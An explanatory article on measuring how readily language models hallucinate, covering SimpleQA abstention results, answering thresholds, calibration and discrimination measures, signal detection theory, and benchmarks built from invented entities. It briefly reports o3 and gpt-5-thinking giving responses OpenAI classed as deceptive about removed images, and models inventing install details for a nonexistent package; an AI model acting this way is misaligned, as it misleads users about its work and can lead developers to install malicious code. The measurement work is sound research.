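# Measuring how readily language models hallucinate

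## What is measured, and why it is a matter of degree

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state things as fact with little or no support for them. For example, a model may make up a date when asked for a stranger's birthday, or a phrase when asked what an obscure acronym stands for. Researchers call this hallucination. Some models hallucinate far more readily than others, and a single model does it more in some situations than in others. Researchers can try to measure this readiness separately from how much the model knows.

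OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows why accuracy and error rate need to be measured separately. It compares two of the company's small reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single undisputed answer. Without web access, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

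Similar accuracy doesn't quite prove similar knowledge, since o4-mini's total includes any correct guesses on questions that its successor left unanswered. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested both models again (calling the newer one GPT-5-mini) and added a condition that settles most of the doubt. They told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess when unsure.

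| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Original, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun, no instruction | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, no instruction | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

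Under the instruction to guess, a gap of 56 points in the error rate shrank to less than 3, and GPT-5-mini came out slightly more accurate. So most of the original gap reflects when each model answers, and little of it reflects what each model knows. The rerun also gives a rough idea of what GPT-5-mini had been holding back. Its abstentions fell by 61.7 points and its correct answers rose by 5.8, which suggests that it would have been right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had declined. (The figure is rough because the instruction may have changed its other answers too.)

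The same pattern appears in an earlier pair of models from two different companies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, reports results for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Haiku answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini only 8.6%. Haiku left 75.3% unattempted and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o-mini left 0.9% unattempted and got 90.5% wrong.

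### Hallucination, evidence and abstention

Published definitions of hallucination differ on whether a hallucinated answer must be false. OpenAI's 2025 announcement defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) also included answers "unsubstantiated by evidence". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the material in the prompt, whether or not that output is true.

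From here on, a hallucination is content that a model asserts as fact without adequate support in what it has learned or been given. Several words in this definition need more precise meanings.

Evidence is whatever supports an answer. Stored evidence is knowledge that training has left in the model, and supplied evidence is material in the prompt or the output of a tool such as a search engine. Stored evidence doesn't include everything in the training data. A fact that appeared once among billions of documents may have left no usable trace, in which case a model that produces it has guessed. This definition differs slightly from that of Bang and colleagues, who use the training data itself as the reference.

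Asserting something means presenting it as true. A model that invents a bookshop asserts that the shop exists when describing it to a tourist, but not when writing it into a novel. Abstention is declining to answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. Ideally it tracks the evidence for the answer, but it is not itself evidence. Researchers get a model's confidence from its output probabilities or ask it to state a percentage. Wei and colleagues asked for a percentage and, as a further indicator of confidence, put the same question to the model 100 times and counted how often it gave its most common answer.

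### False answers and unsupported answers

A model can give a correct answer without any basis for it. In OpenAI's example, a model has no information about someone's birthday but answers "September 10" anyway, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Even when the date is correct, the model has no more basis for asserting it than when it is wrong.

A true answer can count as a hallucination if the source named in the question doesn't support it. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that claims the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers Paris, they count the answer as a hallucination.

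The reverse case is an answer that is false but well supported. A model whose training data ends in September 2023, asked in late 2024 which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics, answers Tokyo. This is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but the model's training data supported it. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. The distinction matters in practice because newer data would fix the Tokyo answer, whereas the remedy for the birthday question is for the model to abstain.

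A benchmark cannot directly measure whether an answer is supported. Its graders compare the answer with a reference answer, so most benchmarks count the wrong answers a model gives when it could have abstained, and use that count as a proxy for unsupported answers. The count misses lucky guesses, and it wrongly includes supported falsehoods and correct answers that are marked wrong because the reference answer is mistaken. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of the questions in SimpleQA are faulty. Good question design can reduce these errors. Wei and colleagues required every question to be answerable as of the end of 2023 and to have an answer that would not change, which removes most cases like Tokyo for models with later training data. There is also a theoretical reason to accept the proxy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that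 if the training data contained no errors, a false statement could not be grounded in it, so every factual error would also be unsupported. Real training data does contain errors, but for dates of birth and prize winners it may have few enough for the argument to hold approximately.

Asking a model the same question several times can sometimes show that its answers lack support, even without a reference answer. In the same preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn, but the disagreement alone is good evidence that the model lacked the information. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for this kind of hallucination,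 in which a model answers without sufficient knowledge and its answers vary arbitrarily between attempts. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that a model has the knowledge, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

### An answer, a confidence and a threshold

Two models that know about equally much can behave very differently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to think about why, using a two-stage process adapted from research on how people and animals decide whether to commit to a choice. The model first forms an answer, with some confidence *c* that the answer is correct. It then answers if *c* is above an answering threshold *T*, or abstains if *c* is below it.

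The cut is soft in practice. Kumaran and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the chance of abstaining, which for questions of average difficulty amounts to

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − T)/τ))

where τ sets how gradually the model passes from abstaining to answering. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA with an added option to abstain, they estimated *T* at about 77% and τ at about 20 percentage points. On that curve GPT-4o abstains half the time when its confidence is 77%, about 62% of the time when its confidence is 67%, and still about 27% of the time at 97%.

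A threshold for answering implies a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues use this relation in their 2026 paper to turn penalties into thresholds. Conversely, a threshold of 77% suits someone for whom one wrong answer cancels out a little over three right ones. If wrong answers lose no points, as when accuracy is the only score, the best threshold is zero and the model should always guess. This is OpenAI's main explanation of why training leaves models so willing to guess.

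GPT-4o's 77% depends on the experiment as much as on the model. The prompt encouraged caution, with a reminder that it is "better to be safe than sorry", and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. In Wei and colleagues' test, where it wrote its own answers, it left 1.0% unattempted. The tests differ in format as well as in prompt, so the difference can't be attributed to the wording alone, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold for abstaining.

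Kumaran and colleagues offer the two stages as a functional description and don't claim that a network holds *T* in an identifiable place. The description still distinguishes two possible explanations for o4-mini's results. A model may answer nearly everything because its threshold is close to zero, or because it is so confident in bad guesses that they clear an ordinary threshold. The error rate looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring the model's calibration (how well its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct) and its discrimination (how well its confidence separates questions it can answer from those it can't).

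### Three senses of degree

When people say one model is more prone to hallucinate than another, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean **how often** the model asserts something without support. The SimpleQA figures measure this most directly. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini failed to answer 76 correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 75 of those, or 99%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figure was 26 of 78, or 33%. From here on, "hallucination rate" means wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. (OpenAI's system card uses the same name for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so its figures are 75% and 26%.) Frequencies depend heavily on the questions. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got wrong, so nobody should expect o4-mini to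 be wrong three times in four on the questions people ordinarily ask.

How readily a model hallucinates may mean how little evidence it needs before it answers, which depends on its confidence threshold. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and well-calibrated confidence, but one answers above 20% confidence and the other above 60%. They behave almost identically on questions where their confidence is either 5% or 95%, so a test made up of such questions would find no difference between them. They differ only on questions where they have partial knowledge, but the difference there can be large.

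Or they may mean **how firmly** the model words its claim. "September 30" commits a speaker to more than "sometime in autumn", an example from Kalai and colleagues' preprint, and "I would guess September 30" falls somewhere between. The usual grades barely reflect this. SimpleQA's graders mark an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect even if the model hedged it, so a model that hedges its wrong guesses gets the same score as one that states them flatly. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, the grading instructions accept a correct answer even when the model adds that it is not sure and would have to double check. OpenAI's announcement describes a hallucination as an answer given "confidently", but then equates the hallucination rate with an error rate that includes hedged errors. Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that sorting responses into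 correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that evaluations ought to handle phrases like "I would guess".

### What a claim about a tendency requires

A single invented answer shows that a model can hallucinate. To show that it tends to, researchers need to find invented answers repeatedly over many questions, and use the same measurement to compare the model with other models or across different conditions.

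Bang and colleagues say that a benchmark should give similar results when the same model is tested repeatedly, and that differences between models should exceed the differences within one. The o4-mini comparison easily meets this requirement. With 4,326 questions, chance in the choice of questions moves an error rate by only about 1.3 percentage points either way (a 95% interval). The newer model changed by more than that in the rerun, from 26% wrong to 20.8% and from 52% abstentions to 63.2%, presumably because something in the set-up had changed. This hardly matters when the gap between the models is around 50 points, but it would make a gap of 4 points unreliable, even with a large number of questions.

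A claim about how readily a model hallucinates should also state the conditions of the test. For example, GPT-5-mini guesses less than o4-mini when the prompt contains only the question, but only slightly less when the prompt asks for a best guess.

OpenAI's system card gives some reason to doubt that one number can describe a model across such conditions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while its predecessor o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly, so gpt-5-thinking abstained on about 5% and o3 on almost none. On long answers about people, places and concepts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. When OpenAI asked about images that it had removed from the prompt, it classed 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive and 87% of o3's. On AbstentionBench, a set of underspecified or unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking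 abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it and o3 on 44%.

The newer model does better on every test, so the ranking of these two might hold on other tests, but the size of the difference changes with the test. gpt-5-thinking seems like a habitual guesser if judged only on SimpleQA, but careful if judged only on the missing images. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had trained it on tasks with missing inputs, including images, and rewarded it for saying that it could not complete them. This training could make a model less ready to answer in general, or only when it detects that something is missing from the prompt.

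## Separating the tendency from knowledge and calibration

A researcher needs the model's confidence on each question, as well as its answers, to tell a low answering threshold from overconfidence. Researchers usually summarize that confidence with measures of calibration and discrimination. Both are useful, but neither determines how often the model answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

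ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and the same holds at every other level, its ECE is zero.

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

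ECE and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A second hypothetical model is right on 80% of questions, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.16, but its AUROC is 1, and discarding its answers below 80% confidence would remove every error.

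Cacioli also shows with real models that better discrimination can outweigh lower overall accuracy. He kept only the more confident half of each model's answers to a set of trivia questions. Before this selection, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was more accurate than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (62.7% against 58.4%). Among the answers he kept, Llama was more accurate (82.8% against 80.1%), because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

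### One calibrated model at three thresholds

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on 40 of them, 0.5 on 30 and 0.1 on the other 30. If it has to answer every question, it gets 36, 15 and 3 right, or 54 in total. The table shows what happens when it answers only if its confidence is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, as a share of attempts | Hallucination rate |
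|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 51 | 19 | 30 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% | 6% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row and its ECE is always zero, but the number of wrong answers falls from 46 to 4. The best row can't be chosen from calibration alone, because the choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. By the relation between penalties and thresholds given earlier, a threshold of 0.8 suits someone for whom one wrong answer cancels four right ones, and 0.4 suits someone for whom it cancels two thirds of a right one.

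Discrimination is also the same in every row, with an AUROC of 0.86, provided that the researcher has a confidence for all 100 questions, including the ones the model declined. If the researcher computes the AUROC only from the questions the model attempted, it falls to 0.75 at the middle threshold and to 0.5 at the highest, where all the remaining answers have the same confidence. A cautious model would then look like a poor discriminator because it had declined the questions on which its confidence was low.

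The hallucination rate also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose another calibrated model has confidence 0.9 on 70 of the questions, 0.5 on 20 and 0.1 on 10. With the same threshold of 0.4, it gets 73 right and 17 wrong and abstains on 10. It makes slightly fewer errors than the less knowledgeable model did (17 against 19), but its hallucination rate is 63%, compared with 39%. The rate is higher, even though the threshold is the same, because the model has far fewer low-confidence questions to abstain on, so wrong answers make up a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. A difference in hallucination rate between two models therefore doesn't by itself show that one is readier to guess.

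A badly calibrated model can also hallucinate very little. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 on 90 questions, of which it would get 27 right, and confidence 0.99 on another 10, of which it would get 7 right. Its ECE is very high, about 0.57. But if it answers only when its confidence is above 0.95, it attempts 10 questions and gives 3 wrong answers, fewer than the perfectly calibrated model gave at any of its three thresholds. Recalibrating this model while leaving its threshold at 0.95 would make it abstain on everything. Improving a model's confidence estimates therefore also changes its behaviour, not always as intended, even when the decision rule stays the same.

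### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discrimination from readiness to answer from behaviour alone. Psychologists developed it to study perception, where someone who reports few faint sounds may have poor hearing or be reluctant to say "yes".

To apply it here, a researcher needs a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The hit rate H is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. Hallucinations occur in the misses, when the model answers an unanswerable question.

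Suppose that each question produces some internal signal x of how unanswerable it looks. Among answerable questions x follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and among unanswerable ones it follows a bell curve centred on +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model abstains whenever x is above a cut-off c. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

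Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and it measures how well the model tells unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the curves. Two invented models show how the formulas work.

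| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions (H) | Abstains on answerable questions (FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | 0.84 |

Model B answers half of the unanswerable questions and model A answers only a fifth of them, but the two separate answerable from unanswerable questions equally well. B answers more of the unanswerable ones because it needs a stronger signal before it abstains. Testing only on unanswerable questions would therefore make B look worse at recognising them. Lowering B's criterion to zero would make it behave exactly like A, which declines one answerable question in five.

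**The sign of c depends on the coding.** If abstaining counts as the response, a positive c means that a model leans towards answering. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that reports both quantities for current AI agents, uses this coding. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts acting as the response, so there a positive c means reluctance to act. Switching between the two codings leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so model B would have a c of −0.84 under the second. Comparing c across papers therefore requires checking which behaviour each paper counts as a hit.

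Dong and colleagues tested two models that had almost the same accuracy but opposite problems. On When2Call, which tests whether a model decides correctly when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on examples that need the tool and its accuracy on examples that don't. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

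The same calculation can be tried on the SimpleQA rerun by Kalai and colleagues described earlier. All SimpleQA questions have answers, so "unanswerable" has to mean "the model would get it wrong if made to guess". Without the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's correct answers fell from 21.8% to 16.0% and its wrong answers from 76.7% to 20.8%. If its guesses stayed roughly the same between runs, it declined about 27% of the questions it could answer and about 73% of those it couldn't. That makes d′ about 1.2 and c about zero. These figures are rough because they come from totals, and a proper estimate would match the two runs question by question.

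No such estimate is possible for o4-mini. It abstained on 2.6% of the questions and got no fewer right than when it was told to guess, so its false-alarm rate is too close to zero for z(FA) to mean much. Its criterion clearly lies far towards answering, but it abstained too rarely to show whether it could have told correct guesses from wrong ones. Researchers have to measure confidence directly for a model like this.

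*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) applies this distinction to hallucination in general. It treats hallucination as a detection problem in which a model may fail because it lacks knowledge, which the paper classes as a failure of sensitivity, or because its criterion is too liberal. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It is right about the criterion, but it conflates a lack of knowledge with a lack of sensitivity. A model that knows very little can still have excellent sensitivity if it reliably declines to answer when it doesn't know. Models hallucinate when they lack knowledge and either fail to detect that or detect it and answer anyway.

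There is some evidence that models often detect when an input is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports on 30 combinations of model and dataset, using an internal score whose sign matched the model's eventual decision to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The score separated answerable from unanswerable inputs well above chance, but it still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. That rate ranged from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

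Misses occur at any criterion when the curves overlap, so the 27% miss rate could reflect weak sensitivity rather than a criterion set too high. Model A, with a d′ of 1.68, would have to abstain on about 48% of the answerable questions to cut its misses from 20% to 5%. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at the false alarms as well as the misses.

Discrimination also depends partly on knowledge. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that a model's performance on a task limits how informative its confidence can be, since both draw on the same underlying information. A higher AUROC may therefore mean only that the model is better at the task. Their remedy is meta-d′, the task sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual sensitivity, d′,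 shows how much of the available information the ratings use.

They tried this on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. One task was to detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5 was much better at this task, with a d′ more than twice that of either other model. The differences in the ratio were too small to be of clear practical importance, so GPT-5 was not clearly better at judging its own performance given the information it had.

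The correction works for tasks with two possible responses, but Cacioli argues that it can't be carried over to open-ended questions, where a model writes its own answer. Treating "correct" and "wrong" as the two responses means that d′ and meta-d′ are both calculated from the same table, which pushes their ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. For factual questions, it is therefore sensible to report accuracy alongside AUROC and to be careful when comparing discrimination between models that differ widely in accuracy.

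### Cacioli's study of three small models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, March 2026), an earlier preregistered study, is the most direct test of signal detection theory on factual questions. It evaluated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which has no instruction tuning. Each model answered 8,000 questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials.

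Because these models gave answers throughout the main test, Cacioli defines hits and false alarms differently from the sense used above. He treats correct answers as the signal and wrong answers as the noise, and he measures confidence as the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) of its answer. A hit is a correct answer above a given level of confidence, and a false alarm is a wrong answer above it. A strongly negative c means that both right and wrong answers usually exceed that level. Here c reflects how high a model's confidence is, which is related to its willingness to answer, but it does not measure whether the model chooses to answer or abstain.

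Cacioli predicted that ECE would miss differences that sensitivity and criterion reveal. On TriviaQA at temperature 1, Llama-3-Instruct had an ECE of 0.089, a sensitivity of 1.39 and a criterion (c) of −2.40. Mistral had an ECE of 0.112, a sensitivity of 1.97 and a criterion of −2.69. Sensitivity here is d_a, a version of d′ that allows the two curves to have different widths. Llama looked better calibrated, but Mistral seemed much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli concluded that Mistral needed a change of criterion, not more capability.

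This ranking of the two models didn't last. The scoring software compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and a hand check of 1,200 answers found a missed-match rate (correct answers marked wrong) of 30.1%. Cacioli argued at the time that this would not affect comparisons between conditions, because a model's answers are similarly wordy at every temperature. But wordiness differs between models, and in the July 2026 version of his follow-up, Cacioli reports that the software had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed when the right answer was inside a longer sentence.

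With corrected labels, Llama-3-Instruct has a sensitivity of 1.35 and Mistral 1.12. The follow-up also grouped confidence scores into bins with equal numbers of answers, which cut Mistral's lead from 0.58 to 0.09 even on the old labels. Correcting the labels then put Mistral 0.23 behind Llama. The original data had already given reason to doubt Mistral's lead, because Llama had the higher AUROC, at 0.77 against 0.71.

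Even the corrected figures may change again, because a further check found that 18.4% of the answers the improved software rejected were correct, and that this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The general point about ECE doesn't depend on these two models, since the imaginary pair at the start of this section establishes it. But the grading errors are a good reason to distrust a difference in sensitivity until someone has checked the grading separately for each model.

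#### Temperature

Raising a model's sampling temperature makes it more likely to choose less probable tokens. Cacioli predicted that changing the temperature would work like changing the payoffs in a perception experiment. Paying people more for each sound they detect makes them readier to report one without improving their hearing, so temperature should have changed c but not AUROC.

That prediction failed. The criterion did move, from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest, but AUROC also rose in all six combinations of model and dataset. The increases were between 0.07 and 0.15, above the 0.016 that Cacioli had set as the largest change he would treat as no change. Accuracy fell, with Llama-3-Base answering 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at temperature 0.1 and 33.6% at temperature 2.

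The analogy fails because temperature changes which answer the model produces, while a listener's criterion does not change the sound. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of confidence scores and does not take it as a sign that the models had more knowledge.

The results of the follow-up were somewhat different. In it, he measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness a model's confidence removes. Between temperatures 0.3 and 1, this amount stayed nearly flat for three of the four models while accuracy fell, and changed materially only for Llama-3-Base. The measure, the labels and the range of temperatures all differ from those of the first study, so it isn't clear how much of the earlier rise in AUROC was real. Neither result supports using temperature to adjust the answering threshold, so temperature should be fixed and reported when measuring hallucination.

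Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A prompt urging caution led Llama-3-Instruct to refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%. The criterion barely moved on the questions they answered, and sensitivity dropped by 0.11 to 0.25. This comparison used the old labels, and the models are small, compressed to run on a single graphics card, and well behind current systems. Cacioli leaves open whether any of the results carry over to larger models.

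### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the cut-off alone will change d′. Suppose x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for answerable questions, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for unanswerable ones. With the cut-off at 0, the model abstains on 91% of the unanswerable questions and 50% of the answerable ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.33. With the cut-off at 2, the rates are 50% and 2.3%, and the formula gives 2.00. A researcher who saw only those rates would think the less cautious model was better at spotting unanswerable questions, though both cases have the same curves.

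The standard check is to plot z(H) against z(FA) at many levels of confidence. Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1. In Cacioli's first study the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, which implies that confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. In the follow-up, with different bins and corrected labels, they ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for Llama-3-Base. So the relative widths differ between models, and which curve is wider can depend on the method. These curves describe correct and wrong answers, so they don't show how wide the curves for answerable and unanswerable questions would be. But they give no reason to assume those widths are equal, and a single pair of abstention rates can't test that assumption.

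The value of c depends on which questions are in the test, because its zero point is the midpoint between the two curves. Suppose a researcher makes model A's unanswerable questions easier to recognise, shifting their curve by one standard deviation. If the model's cut-off stays where it was, it still abstains on 20% of the answerable questions, but it now abstains on about 97% of the unanswerable ones. Its d′ rises from 1.68 to 2.68, as it should, because the two kinds of question are now easier to tell apart. But c falls from 0 to −0.5, as if the model had become more cautious.

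To get around this, Dong and colleagues built a test with a fixed zero. Models judge whether using a tool is wise in a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room, and a rule computes how much the action would help or harm. This showed the level of benefit at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". In a panel of 18 models, sensitivity on this test predicted sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks. The criterion on this test had almost no correlation with c on three of the four, and the correlation on the fourth depended on three models. How readily a model acts in one test may therefore be a poor predictor of how readily it will act, or answer, in another.

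Dong and colleagues show that the criterion and sensitivity can move separately. They shifted the internal activations of four models towards acting, then trained each model to imitate its shifted copy. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity. They could rule out all but a small change in sensitivity for two of the models, but not for the other two.

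The criterion reflects every bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "no" meant "act", for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent bias against acting was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 still had a bias against acting after the correction. A hallucination test that asks "Can you answer this question?" and counts the "no" replies could have the same problem.

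In a hearing experiment, the experimenter controls the sound, but a language model produces both the answer and the probabilities that researchers use to measure its confidence. Those probabilities partly reflect how natural the wording is. In his first study, Cacioli compared the probabilities that models gave to the dataset's correct answers and to their own wrong answers. In most conditions, the models gave their own wrong answers the higher probability, and sensitivity was about zero. When he replaced those wrong answers with randomly chosen ones, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4.

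The models evidently had some information about which answers were right, but the fluency of their mistakes hid it. This matters for telling a low threshold from overconfidence, because a fluent mistake can pass a high threshold. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage avoids using token probabilities but gives a much coarser measure. Cacioli cites work by Dai (2026) in which more than 78% of stated confidences were one of three round numbers.

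**A criterion that changes with the prompt.** *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives evidence that c is not a stable trait of a model, though the theory would be most convenient if it were. The evidence comes from a different task, in which models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models and the assistant models made from them by further training.

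Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, and compared the results in 72 combinations of model, training stage, set of texts and order of the answer options. Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of them, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion could not show a change. The average shift over all 72 was 1.19, larger than the gap of 0.84 between models A and B. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average. One base model, OLMo 2, called 89% of a set of chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other.

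Sensitivity was steadier. It changed by 0.14 on average when the stated share changed, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt.

Judging who wrote a text differs from deciding whether to answer a question, and his models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters. But Servajean and Servajean found the same kind of shift in larger models. When the prompt described one of two responses as high-risk, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all shifted their criteria in the direction appropriate to the risk. GPT-4o's very different abstention rates under a cautious prompt and a plain one also fit this pattern. A value of c taken from a single prompt therefore can't be attributed to the model alone, and a difference in c between two models isn't very informative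 unless both were given the same prompts, preferably several.

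## Choosing questions for which evidence is absent or weak

A hallucination test needs questions that the model lacks the evidence to answer. These are hard to find, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another, and a question with no answer today may have one next year. Test-makers usually invent the subject of a question, pose an impossible or incomplete question, ask about an obscure fact, or give the model a document with the answer removed. The right response isn't always "I don't know", and each kind of question needs its own checks.

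### Invented people, terms and packages

The simplest way to ensure that a model has no stored evidence about a subject is to invent the subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with SyntHal, a benchmark of 3,000 questions, 200 for each of 15 relations, such as who runs a company, what instrument a person plays or which constellation a star belongs to. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate lists of name parts, removed any that pointed to real things, and combined the rest into subjects like Dalete Systems, Tedoso Hall and the star Bolo-03459. The right response is to say that no information is available, and any specific answer counts as a hallucination.

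Names made from ordinary parts sometimes turn out to be real. Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for the subject of every question and flagged only 5 of the 3,000, all about superheroes. Such a search can't find people who aren't famous, though. One of the questions asks for the father of Emily Brown, a name that many real people must share. A model still shouldn't name a father, because it can't tell which Emily Brown the question refers to, but the question partly tests whether the model notices the ambiguity.

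Software packages are easier to check because public registries list the ones that exist. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy as worded. Many of these name a package or feature that doesn't exist. One asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, which nobody had published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Of the 17 open-weight models they tested, 16 treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. A test-maker has to repeat the registry check each time the test is run, because registries change. For example, attackers can register names that models tend to invent, so that developers who follow a model's instructions install malicious code.

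Characters from novels and films don't count as invented for this purpose. A model has plenty of stored evidence about Sherlock Holmes and should be able to give his address. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates statements about such characters from statements about newly made-up entities.

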